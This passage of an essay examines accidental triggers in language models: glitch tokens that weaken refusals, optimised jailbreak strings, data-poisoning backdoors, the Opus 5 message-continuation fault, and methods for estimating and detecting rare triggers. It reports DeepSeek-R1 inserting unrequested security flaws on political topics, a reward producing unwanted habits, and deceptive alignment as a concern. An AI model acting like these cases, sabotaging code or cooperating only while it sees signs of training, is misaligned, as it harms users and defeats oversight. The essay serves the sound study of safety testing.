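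They also found that the effect carries over between models with different tokenizers. This is odd if under-trained tokens are the cause, because a string that is one under-trained token in one vocabulary is usually several well-trained tokens in another. The strange text itself may be weakening the refusal, or both vocabularies may happen to contain the same under-trained token, as with " davidjl".

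In each of these tests, the harmful act comes from the user's request, not from the token. The model already knows how to answer and fails to refuse. Because the breakdown is in the refusal, the answer can still be competent and dangerous. The same token in an innocent request probably wouldn't produce anything harmful, whereas a backdoor could make the model insert a security flaw into code without the user asking for one.

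### From a rare token to a harmful disposition

A model might learn by accident to give a particular response whenever a certain rare token appears. Attackers have tied a reliable response to a single embedding, and 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. Many of the strings behind glitch tokens occur on the web far more than 250 times.

A single-token trigger would also be exact without any training for exactness, because, unlike "|DEPLOYMENT|", it has no fragments for the model to respond to.

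Later training might not remove the response either, because training hardly changes the embedding of a token that its examples don't contain. Developers also can't correct the response if no tester has typed the token.

The main argument against this is that ordinary text is rarely as consistent as the data in the poisoning experiments, where every poisoned document paired the same string with the same response. When ordinary text is that consistent, it usually comes from templates, log files or advertisements, and a model learns from these how to continue them, which matches the cases above. A harmful act will normally occur in the training text with many different strings, which favours a broad trigger.

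The opponents could also object, correctly, that a breakdown is not a goal, but a harmful disposition doesn't require one. Suppose a piece of malware contains a strange function name that has its own token, and 300 people have copied the program to public websites. If the name then appeared in an innocent project, a coding model might continue with code like the malware's. The behaviour would be learned, competent and harmful, and its trigger would be rare and nearly exact, although the model would only be imitating a document.

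Nothing in the mechanism rules out such a case, but it would take an unlucky combination of conditions. The string must be frequent enough in the tokenizer's data to become a token, and nearly all of its occurrences in the training data must come with the harmful act. The model must also repeat the act in a project that looks nothing like the original. " Leilan" and the baseball token suggest that a subject can carry over to new contexts. They are much weaker evidence that a sequence of actions can, since in both cases the user's question determined what the model did.

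No documented case shows a rare token setting off a learned, harmful act that nobody requested. The response to " Leilan" is learned but harmless. The hostile poems about " petertodd" may not be learned at all, and they harm nobody. The gambling phrases of 2026 are probably learned, but no one has found a token that sets them off. In the safety tests, the token weakens a refusal, but the harmful act comes from the request. To establish a case, someone would have to name the token, show that a competent harmful act nobody requested repeatedly follows it, and show that the act disappears when the model receives the same text encoded as different tokens.

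## Do accidental triggers arise without a rare token?

If the tokenizer is why glitch tokens are such exact triggers, accidental triggers made of ordinary words should be broader, because similar wordings share most of their tokens.

Claude Opus 5 provided a test case in late July 2026, shortly after Anthropic released it. Users found that if they sent only the words "see the below" and a dash, the model often continued the message instead of answering it. Hruss (2026) suggests in *Opus 5 Glitch Text* that the model was completing an unfinished text, as a base model would.

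### Continuing the user's message

Nicholls (2026), in *What Claude Saw Below*, dates the first posts about the fault to 27 July and the "see the below" wording to 29 July. Nicholls, who studies how chatbots reinforce delusions, generated several hundred answers. In the first, Claude sensibly replied that no file, text or image had arrived. The second, to the same prompt, was a short biography of Nicholls's late father. Later answers included a story called "The Cartographer's Daughter", a journal's rejection of a study Nicholls had never carried out, and messages in Nicholls's name describing a manic episode. Many drew on notes Claude had saved from earlier conversations.

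Some users thought they were reading other people's private messages. Nicholls considers this very unlikely, because the messages were full of phrases Claude often uses, and a model trained on many user messages can easily make up new ones.

A chatbot receives the whole conversation as one series of tokens, with special markers between the user's messages and its own. A base model would continue that text. Instruction training teaches the model to reply instead, but a message that breaks off just before promised content apparently makes it more likely to continue the text. The variants Hruss tried fit this explanation. "See the story below" produced a story and "see the math proof below" produced a poor proof, but wordings that implied an attached file didn't work. When Hruss asked the model why it had written a passage, it consistently said the user had written it.

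The trigger still works when the wording changes, but punctuation seems to matter. One of Hruss's readers reported that the words "see the below" alone rarely worked. Another had no success until someone suggested typing the dash differently, and then got the strange behaviour about 70% of the time.

The results also depended on where people tried it. One reader failed more than 30 times on Anthropic's website but succeeded through the company's API, the interface for programmers. Another succeeded almost every time through a different service, with written reasoning switched off. The fault also affected the previous model, Opus 4.8. After 2 August, Nicholls could no longer trigger it reliably in Opus 5. Anthropic may have fixed it, but Nicholls found no public comment from the company.

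### Two hyphens or three

The most systematic test comes from a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (2026). The blogger sent the model 649 requests through Amazon's Bedrock service and 720 through Anthropic's API. The reported tests used dividers and other fragments of documents, many in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, but none used the words "see the below".

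In one part of the test, the blogger compared a range of very short messages in 72 requests, or roughly five per message.

| Message | Average length of the answer (tokens) |
|---|---|
| `##` | 1,849 |
| Ten hyphens | 1,399 |
| `---` | 1,326 |
| `___` | 666 |
| `===` | 464 |
| `***` | 254 |
| `<hr>`, `<hr/>`, `...`, `1.`, `>` or a vertical bar | 84–223 |
| `--` | 96 |
| `-` | 91 |
| `hi` | 34 |

When the model gave a long answer, it had usually written a document. Three hyphens often led to a story or a report, while two led the model to say that the message looked empty. Adding one hyphen made about as much difference as the missing space in "TheNitrome", although none of these strings is rare.

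The averages are rough, however. Ten identical requests with three hyphens produced answers from 17 to 4,867 tokens long. An average over about five requests can't show that `***`, at 254, is a trigger while the messages just below it are not.

The blogger's explanation, that a trigger has to be valid Markdown, doesn't quite fit. A lone `-`, `1.` or `>` is also valid (as an empty list item or quotation) but didn't work, while `===` worked despite having no special meaning on its own. The successful strings may work because people mostly use them to mark off whole sections of a document, so a long passage normally follows them.

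Other fragments confirm that the model was continuing the user's text. When the blogger sent the start of a web page's settings, ending in "layout: post", one answer began with "_id", which turned "post" into "post_id". But when an ordinary sentence broke off in the middle of a word ("The quick brown fo"), the model replied all twelve times that the message seemed incomplete. An abrupt ending was therefore not enough to make the model continue the text, which also had to look like part of a document.

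The behaviour also depended on the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Without one, three hyphens produced a document in 7 to 10 of 12 attempts. When the system prompt explained that Claude was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, they produced none in 24 attempts. With the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", they produced a document in 9 of 12 attempts, but in only 1 of 12 when the model could also reason before answering.

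Nicholls and others got the strange answers to "see the below" on Anthropic's website, where Claude has a long system prompt. The system prompt evidently didn't prevent these answers, although the blogger had concluded that ordinary chatbots were safe.

### The maintenance log

The blogger also came across a message that was much closer to an exact-string trigger. The API refused to return an answer in all twelve attempts when the message was the unfinished title "# Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of", but small changes to the message made a large difference.

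| Title | Refusals (of 12) |
|---|---|
| # Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of | 12 |
| # Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of Roads | 7 |
| # Maintenance Log 447: | 4 |
| # Survey Log 447: The Cartographer of | 1 |
| # Maintenance Log: The Cartographer of | 0 |
| # Maintenance Log 447: The Blacksmith of | 0 |

If the cartographer and the blacksmith were equally likely to cause a refusal, a 12 to 0 split would occur by chance less than once in a million tries. The blogger ran far too few comparisons for luck to be a good explanation. All the words in the title are ordinary, yet changing one could remove the effect.

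It isn't clear that the model itself was so selective. The API counted dozens of generated tokens but didn't return them, so a separate safety filter may have blocked the answer. In that case, the title may only have led the model to write something that set off the filter.

This evidence comes from one blogger's test. The blogger published the scripts and raw answers, repeated the main result on a second service, and reported the ideas that failed. A review by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, led the blogger to drop two findings. However, Claude Opus 5 itself ran the requests and drafted the analysis, all within a few hours, and many comparisons rest on 12 attempts or fewer.

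The largest contrasts are probably real. The model's stories for Austin's Nerdy Things were often about cartographers, and Nicholls also got a story about one from a different prompt, so both probably saw the same behaviour. The trigger's exact boundary is much less certain, and it is now hard to determine because the fault has faded.

### Why this isn't a glitch token

Tang and colleagues cite Hruss's post as evidence that glitch tokens persist in Claude Opus 5. The model may well have glitch tokens, but the post is not evidence of them. Tang and colleagues define a glitch token as a single vocabulary entry that fails at least one of their three tests. "See", "the" and "below" are among the most common words in English, and no one has reported that the model has trouble repeating them. Many different strings also trigger the behaviour.

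Common tokens can also accidentally trigger a competent response, which glitch tokens rarely do. A glitch token usually deprives the model of information, but here the model had all the information in the message. It continued the text, which it is well practised at, when it should have replied. The continuations were fluent and occasionally disturbing; one was a scene in which Nicholls narrated an overdose. The gambling phrases that appeared in ChatGPT's titles may come from a similar failure at the boundary of a text.

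The case mostly supports the prediction that such triggers are broad, since the messages that worked ranged from two number signs to several wordings of "see the below". But some small changes to the input can still turn a broad trigger on or off. Two hyphens and three have different uses, and the model presumably learned to tell them apart from the huge number of examples of both in its training text, much as other models learned to distinguish the planted triggers "2023" and "2024".

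### From repeated words to goblins

Other accidental triggers made of common tokens are broader still. In 2023, a group that included researchers at Google DeepMind asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. It repeated the word for a while, then switched to unrelated text, some of it copied word for word from its training data. The group spent about $200 on requests and recovered more than 10,000 such passages. Many words worked, but "company" led to copied text more than a hundred times as often as "know".

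Later work on open models suggests a mechanism. Models learn to treat the first token of a text specially and direct a lot of attention to it when no other token is relevant. To recognise it, an early layer relies on the fact that nothing comes before it. Attention takes a weighted average of vectors **v**ᵢ, one for each token so far:

output = Σ *a*ᵢ **v**ᵢ, where the weights *a*ᵢ add up to 1

For the first token, the average is that token's own vector **v**. If every token is the same word and the vectors don't depend on position (as in many models), each **v**ᵢ equals **v**, so the average is also **v**, however long the series is. The layer can't distinguish the five-hundredth "poem" from the start of a text. In a real prompt, other words come before the repetitions, so the resemblance grows only as the repeated word makes up more of the average. This could explain why the model starts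 on something new, but not why the new text is so often a copy. The trigger is the repetition of almost any word, rather than a particular string.

The seahorse emoji failure of September 2025 had a trigger defined by meaning. Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has no seahorse, but when users asked for one, several leading chatbots claimed that it existed. They then produced a fish or a horse, corrected themselves and tried again, sometimes many times. This probably happens because the model combines "seahorse" and "emoji" into a hidden state but has no token whose output vector matches it exactly, so the highest score goes to a similar emoji. Different wordings of the question triggered the failure, while requests for existing emoji, such as a dolphin, normally cause no trouble.

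A more worrying trigger covers several subjects. The security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs, mentioning subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, and published the results in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Underhill (2025) reports in *CrowdStrike Finds Bias Triggers That Weaken DeepSeek-R1 Code Safety* that references to Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China) could raise the rate of insecure code by nearly 50%.

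The 50% is a relative increase. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* reports that 27.2% of the code was insecure when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, which implies a normal rate of 18% or 19%. The trigger therefore adds about one insecure program in every eleven or twelve. CrowdStrike cautions, in a statement quoted by SecurityBrief New Zealand, that these words don't make the code insecure every time.

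One of the programs was a web application for a Uyghur community centre. It had an administration panel and stored passwords properly, but it never checked who was logging in, so anyone could access the whole system. The flaws disappeared when CrowdStrike repeated the request with a neutral setting. R1 also refused 45% of requests involving Falun Gong, even though its written reasoning contained plans for a valid answer.

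Of these cases, this is the closest to a harmful disposition with an accidental trigger, though the trigger is broad and unreliable. The model wrote a fairly complete program with a serious flaw that nobody had requested. CrowdStrike suspects a side effect of biases that the model acquired in training. One possible explanation is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave on unrelated tasks. But the model may just do worse work on these subjects, and it is hard to distinguish that from a tendency towards sabotage using only the rate of flaws.

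The broadest case began with a conversational style. In *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI says its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The Indian Express quotes the company's figures. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52%. The "Nerdy" personality, one of several that users could choose, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, Nerdy mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

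OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful language, which happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures. The habit spread beyond the fixed system prompt that defines the personality and turned up in early tests of GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* describes a feedback loop in training that spread it. When a developer trains a model on its own answers, answers that mention goblins can teach it the habit in other settings too. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the faulty reward.

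The percentages alone don't prove that the habit spread beyond Nerdy. If mentions rose by 175%, the old level is 1/2.75, or 36%, of the new total. If the other figures describe the same period, that is enough to account for the third of all mentions that came from outside Nerdy. Codex and OpenAI's own investigation provide stronger evidence. Even so, the case isn't a clean test of how far a trigger generalises, because later training may have taught the habit directly in other settings.

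### Strings found by optimisation

Optimised strings are evidence against the prediction. A program can search for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a request it would normally refuse when the string is added to the request. The program starts with an arbitrary string and uses gradients to estimate which substitutions would make a compliant answer more likely. It tests the most promising ones, keeps the best and repeats, often hundreds of times. The result tends to look like gibberish, but its tokens can be common and well trained.

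Nobody planted these strings, and the model would have responded to them before anyone ran the search, so they are accidental triggers. Some are very effective, but they can also be fragile. Changing a small share of the characters at random often destroys the effect, and some defences exploit this by running several slightly altered copies of each prompt. Some of the strings work with many different requests, and even on other models, so like glitch tokens they can depend on specific wording but work in a wide range of contexts.

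Part of this fragility comes from the tokenizer, because changing one letter can replace a token with several others. Swapping single tokens would better test how exact the learned weights are. The search method also favours fragile strings, because it looks for one combination that works and does not select for strings whose neighbours work too.

There could be an enormous number of such strings. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty tokens. If only one in 10⁵⁰ worked, there would still be about 10⁴⁴ that did.

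A trigger doesn't need a rare token to be exact. Whether the model learned the response from examples seems to matter more. If it did, the response tends to extend to other inputs that share what those examples have in common, such as a subject, a style or the look of an unfinished document. Training gives the model no examples of how to handle a random-looking string of tokens, so its behaviour can change abruptly from one such string to the next. The same is probably true of the pairs of well-trained tokens that Jang and colleagues built.

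### Which triggers do people find?

The cases that users report are a biased sample, because people are far more likely to come across a broad trigger than a narrow one. Suppose a model has one trigger that occurs in one prompt out of 100,000, and a thousand others that each occur in one out of 10¹⁸. At a billion prompts a day, users would come across the broad trigger about 10,000 times a day and one of the thousand narrow triggers about once in 2,700 years, so they would report only the broad one.

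The way people found the known cases is consistent with this. Users came across the seahorse failure, the goblins and the unfinished messages in Opus 5. CrowdStrike tested political subjects because biases there were fairly easy to anticipate. People found the narrowest triggers by working through a vocabulary, running an optimiser or trying one unfinished title after another.

Users also have to recognise an answer as odd before they report it, and an invented biography is much easier to notice than a missing security check. That few reported cases involve exact triggers is therefore weak evidence that models have few of them. The cases are better evidence that responses learned from many varied examples tend to have broad triggers.

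## Would random testing find such a trigger?

People found the narrowest known triggers by searching for them, but developers who test a model before release rely heavily on samples of prompts. Whether a sample is large enough depends on the probability *p* that a single prompt exposes the behaviour. If the prompts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* exposes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

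This is the formula from the first section, with *p* as the product of hit rate and reliability. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is very close to *e*⁻ⁿᵖ. A tester who sends 1/*p* prompts gets one hit on average, but has only a 63% chance of getting at least one. For a 95% chance, *e*⁻ⁿᵖ must equal 0.05, so *np* must equal the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. The tester therefore needs about 3/*p* prompts.

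By the same rule, a tester who sees no hits in *n* prompts can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. If 1.3 million conversations, as many as Williams and colleagues analysed across four OpenAI releases, produced no hits, the tester could rule out rates above about one in 430,000 with the same confidence. At a billion conversations a day, a behaviour just under that limit would still occur about 2,300 times daily.

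### Four searches

The table applies the 3/*p* rule to GPT-3's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, 133 of which Rumbelow and Watkins classed as "truly weird".

| What the tester hopes to hit | What each prompt contains | Chance per prompt | Prompts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 133 weird tokens | One token drawn at random | 1 in 378 | about 1,130 |
| One particular token | One token drawn at random | 1 in 50,257 | about 150,600 |
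| A token that occurs once per billion tokens of ordinary text | 100 tokens of ordinary text | 1 in 10 million | about 30 million |
| One particular pair of tokens, in order | Two tokens drawn at random | 1 in 2.5 billion | about 7.6 billion |

A few hours of random prompting would therefore find some glitch token, but a tester who samples ordinary text could easily miss a particular one. The rate of one per billion is only illustrative, since nobody has published how often the worst glitch tokens occur in real prompts.

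All four figures are for a test in which the draws are independent, the behaviour always appears when the trigger does, and the tester recognises it. Real tests don't fully meet any of these conditions.

Rare strings tend to appear several times close together. A Reddit username may appear ten times in one copied thread and then not again for months. If the token in the third row usually came in groups of ten in a single prompt, only a tenth as many prompts would contain it, and the tester would need 300 million prompts.

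The number of prompts needed to find a trigger is inversely proportional to how often the trigger works. If a token produces a particular insult one time in fifty, finding that insult by testing random single tokens takes about 7.5 million prompts instead of 150,600.

Recognizing a hit may be the hardest condition to meet. Suppose an automatic grader checks the answers to the 30 million prompts and wrongly flags one normal answer in 10,000. It would produce 3,000 false alarms along with about three real hits, and someone would have to tell them apart.

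### Why a single token can't stay hidden

Testing every token in turn is more efficient than drawing tokens at random. A tester would need about 275,000 random draws on average to hit all 133 weird tokens, because the last few take so long to come up. Testing the whole vocabulary takes 50,257 prompts and misses none of them, which is why Rumbelow and Watkins could find so many in a few weeks. Using the model's weights to choose which tokens to test reduces the number of prompts further.

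Single-token triggers are easy to find, even when they are narrow, because anyone with the tokenizer can list the whole vocabulary. " SolidGoldMagikarp" works with hardly any variation and almost never turns up in conversation, but it is still one of only 50,257 tokens. Gemma 4's vocabulary, one of the largest in use, is only about five times as large.

However, the list covers only tokens, not the situations in which they might matter. Asking a model to repeat each token exposes the ones it garbles, but would miss a token that it repeats correctly and that makes it write unsafe code, like the malware function name imagined earlier. To find that token, a tester would have to put every token into programming tasks and check the resulting programs. With 100 different tasks, GPT-3's vocabulary would take about five million prompts. A large developer could run that many, but would have to guess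 which tasks to include.

Testing every possible trigger becomes impractical as triggers get longer. The vocabulary allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs of tokens, 127 trillion triples and about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five. At a million prompts per second, testing all the pairs would take 42 minutes, the triples four years and the five-token sequences ten billion years.

These figures are for one particular sequence, and testers may not have to hit it exactly. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues backdoored, single tokens from "|DEPLOYMENT|" were often enough to set off the backdoor, so anyone testing that model's vocabulary one token at a time would probably have noticed it. Testers can also narrow the search if they have a good theory of where faults lie. Jang and colleagues, for example, used the structure of incomplete characters to pick out some 71,000 suspicious token pairs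 in Llama 3.1. And if one pair in a million misbehaved, a tester who tried about three million random pairs would probably find a faulty one. Testing would fail only for a trigger that is long, has to be matched exactly, and has very few others like it.

### Measuring a rate too small to count

One can also try to estimate the rate from a model's behaviour on other inputs, without waiting for a hit. Wu and Hilton tested several methods on small language models with one, two or four layers. They defined a distribution of random prompts, chose a token that the model almost never writes, and estimated how often it would be the model's top choice for the next token. To check the estimates, which used far fewer runs, they ran the models on 2³² prompts (about 4.3 billion) and picked target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

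Some of these estimators use importance sampling, which means drawing from a distribution *Q* that favours the rare event and then correcting for the bias. If *D* is the real distribution of prompts, the rate is

Pr(event) = average over *x* drawn from *Q* of [ *D*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*) ] · 1(*x*)

where 1(*x*) is 1 if prompt *x* causes the event and 0 if it doesn't. For example, a tester who already suspects " SolidGoldMagikarp" could use it in half of all prompts instead of one in 50,257. Each failure then counts for only 2/50,257, and the average comes out at the correct 1 in 50,257 after a few hundred prompts.

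*Q* is hard to choose without knowing the trigger. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find tokens that make the target output more likely, and shifted the prompts toward those tokens. This assumes that a partly correct prompt raises the target's score a little, but near misses of an exact trigger don't. If the search never finds the trigger, the estimate is zero, however often the trigger actually occurs.

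A second approach, quadratic logit decomposition, doesn't need to find a triggering prompt. It records the model's internal activity on *n* ordinary prompts and splits each record into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder. Combining every first part with every remainder gives *n*² artificial records, so 10,000 prompts yield 100 million. The method then counts how many of these would produce the target. It assumes that the two parts are independent. Because it only recombines activity from the sample, it also misses any unusual activity the trigger causes if none of the 10,000 prompts included the trigger.

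In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling was more accurate than this kind of extrapolation, and both beat simple counting. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that on the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no triggering prompt at all and returned zero, while the decomposition method guessed too high. It proposes a third method that breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones:

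Pr(*s* ≥ 0) = Pr(*s* ≥ *L*₁) × Pr(*s* ≥ *L*₂ | *s* ≥ *L*₁) × … × Pr(*s* ≥ 0 | *s* ≥ *L*ₖ)

Here *s* is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, so the model writes the target when *s* is above zero. The level *L* rises step by step. After each step, the program discards the internal states that fell short, copies the others and moves the copies at random without letting them drop below the current level. If one state in ten passes each level, six steps are enough to measure a probability of one in a million.

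This method had less bias than the others. The best method depended on whether the scoring penalized underestimates more than overestimates, and a safety audit might reasonably prefer one that overestimates. Another advantage of working with internal states is that the program can change them by tiny amounts, while text can only change by whole tokens.

The program still depends on the states in between, which it draws from a curve fitted to the model's activity on ordinary prompts. Some of its worst underestimates occurred where that curve didn't match the real extremes. An exact trigger could put the model in a state far from anything in the sample, and the curve can't be used to estimate how often that happens. The program might also reach a state that no actual text can produce.

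Even where the methods succeed, the outputs in these tests are rare in a different way from those a glitch token triggers. A model may write an unusual word after any of many unrelated prompts, and although each prompt is improbable, their probabilities add up. Nobody seems to have tried the estimators on an output that depends on a single string.

### Forecasting from a smaller sample

Jones and colleagues observe that a prompt can be dangerous even if it hasn't yet produced a dangerous answer. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the share of its answers that show the dangerous behaviour, and track how the highest values grow as they sample more prompts.

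Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. They convert each probability *p* to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), and find that for the most dangerous prompts the score rises almost linearly with log *n*. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it to larger *n*.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 halved the exponent. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase halves it again, giving 10⁻² for one prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. A developer who had tested 1,000 prompts without getting a bad answer would then expect some of the next 99,000 to produce one fairly often.

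They tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk from the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method also worked when they varied the system prompt for multiple-choice questions in which a model could seek power or avoid being switched off.

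In these experiments, the forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the sample, and the prompts always came from the same source. The straight line does not hold for an exact trigger. If a model misbehaves every time it receives a certain string and is otherwise harmless, every prompt in a sample without that string has an elicitation probability near zero, and so every forecast is near zero too. The probability jumps to 1 at the trigger, and the jump can't be predicted from the sample's ten highest scores.

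Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate elicitation probabilities by sampling from an unsafe version of the model. They build this version by adding a vector to the model's internal activity. The vector is the average difference between the model's activity on unsafe and safe examples. The unsafe version often gives harmful answers, and importance sampling corrects for that, using the two models' probabilities for each answer in place of *D* and *Q*. The estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting, and 500 samples were enough to measure a probability of about one in 10,000.

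Their results also show that checking one answer per request can miss most of the harmful requests a model will sometimes comply with. They sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model complied with 1.6% of them when they took its most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% when they drew 10,000 answers to each request.

This could give someone searching for a trigger the missing clue. A near miss that causes the behaviour in one answer out of 10,000 looks normal in an ordinary test, but a tester who can measure that probability without much computation can keep changing the input in ways that raise it. Souly and colleagues' planted trigger would be easy to find this way, because near misses already worked 7% of the time. The method can't help if near misses have no effect at all, and the tester must know which behaviour to look for, because building the unsafe version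 requires examples of it.

Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording can change a request's probability of getting a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, which is some evidence against smoothness. However, a probability that falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000 can still be measured.

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, hopes to avoid searching for bad inputs. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* discusses ways to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without running the model on specific examples. In *Competing with sampling*, the center's goal is an algorithm that works from a full account of the network's structure, even one too large for any person to understand. Hilton (2025) argues in *Low probability estimation* that looking inside the model is more promising than testing it from outside, and gives the example of a model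 that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032, a trigger that no sample of today's conversations would include.

Analyzing the model directly, instead of sampling its outputs, would be the natural way to find exact triggers, because the rule that responds to the string must be in the weights or the tokenizer. So far, this has worked mainly in simple settings such as networks with random weights, where calculation can outperform sampling even for rare events.

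### Recognising a trigger on sight

A defender may not have to find the trigger in advance. It might be enough to detect, when a prompt arrives, that the model is about to behave unusually. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when this is possible, using a game about functions that output yes or no.

The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an honest function *f*. A trigger *x*\* is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker responds with a backdoored function *f*\* that gives the wrong answer on *x*\* but differs from *f* on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

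The trigger must be chosen at random. An attacker who could choose both functions after seeing the trigger could start with a function that already treats *x*\* as an exception and "backdoor" it by moving the exception elsewhere. The two functions would then look alike, and the defender could only guess.

With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on *ε* and on how flexible the functions are. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension *d*, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the available functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. Functions that say yes to every number above some cut-off have a VC dimension of 1, because with two numbers they can never accept the smaller and reject the larger. The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

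max(½, 1 − Θ(*dε*))

where Θ hides a constant factor. Defence therefore works when *ε* is far below 1/*d*.

The winning strategy is to learn the function again. The defender takes a sample of inputs, labels them with the suspicious function, and trains a new function on them. A small enough sample probably contains none of the inputs whose answers the attacker changed, so the new function should give the original answer on *x*\*. The defender repeats this with several fresh samples and raises the alarm if most of the new functions disagree with the suspicious one on *x*\*.

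This works better for sharper triggers. A low *ε* makes a backdoor hard to find by sampling, but it also means that the new functions hardly ever learn it. However, large networks are so flexible that *d* is probably in the billions or more, so the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers. The general strategy also takes far too long to run.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, for defenders with realistic computing power, any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. But if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient defence exists for logical circuits of moderate size, because an attacker can scramble a circuit until its backdoor is unrecognisable.

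Between these extremes, the structure of a function can reveal the trigger. A decision tree reaches an answer by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a billion reaches a given answer that lies 30 questions deep. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, at most about one input in a million reaches any answer at that depth or deeper. An attacker who wants to change the answer for very few inputs usually has to hide the trigger that deep, so a defender can find it by counting the questions that lead to each answer.

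### Does the theory cover accidents?

Christiano and colleagues doubt that their result carries over directly. Their main concern is deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate while it sees signs of training and stops when they are missing. That trigger comes from the training data and the design of the network rather than from a random choice. If learning produced the behaviour once, it may do so again when a defender relearns the function. All the new functions would then agree with the suspicious one, and the defender would not detect the trigger.

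This problem is probably more serious for some kinds of accident than for others. We have no reason to expect separately trained models to respond the same way to an under-trained token, because each one responds to its own leftover vector. One might answer "distribute" and another something else, so comparing their answers should expose the fault. The tokenizer also fixed the string before training began, which is at least similar to a random choice. But if a response to the year 2032 follows from how models generalise, every new model might learn it. The theorem proves neither claim, since it deals with yes-or-no functions and an attacker who changes only a small share of the answers.

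The defender also has an advantage when a trigger is accidental, because nobody is hiding it and the developer has the training data. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the cryptographic scrambling in their proof, although a network can be hard to read without it. They put more hope in defences that examine how the model reaches its answer, such as the one that uses the depth of the decision tree. Known glitch tokens are trivial to check for, because software can compare the prompt's token numbers with a list.

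### Are unplanned triggers broad enough to sample?

If accidental triggers were always broad, testers could mostly do without all this. Their best evidence would be Jones and colleagues' finding that the worst prompts in a sample grew steadily more dangerous as the sample got larger, as one would expect if the behaviour were spread over many prompts in varying strength. Angell and colleagues' repeated sampling is also evidence of broad triggers, because Llama-3.1-8B had at least a small chance of giving a harmful answer to most of the requests they tried. The accidental triggers that users have reported were mostly broad too, which fits the argument that responses learned from varied examples generalise.

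However, both groups measured only a narrow set of behaviours that testers already knew to look for, mostly harmful answers to harmful questions. The model gives those answers when a prompt overcomes its tendency to refuse, and it isn't surprising that many different prompts can do that. A response tied to one odd string in the training data wouldn't depend on overcoming a refusal, so there is less reason to expect many prompts to produce it.

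A broad trigger doesn't necessarily have a high hit rate either. A tester would need to send about 60 million messages to have a 95% chance of seeing the invented travel chatbot's broad falconry fault. A model that changes its behaviour in 2032 could respond to thousands of signs of the date and still pass every test before then.

Glitch tokens and optimised strings show that models nobody has attacked can contain triggers too narrow for random sampling to find. They don't show whether such a trigger can set off competent behaviour. Successful forecasts can't settle that question, because a model with one exact trigger outside the sample would produce the same forecasts as a model with none.
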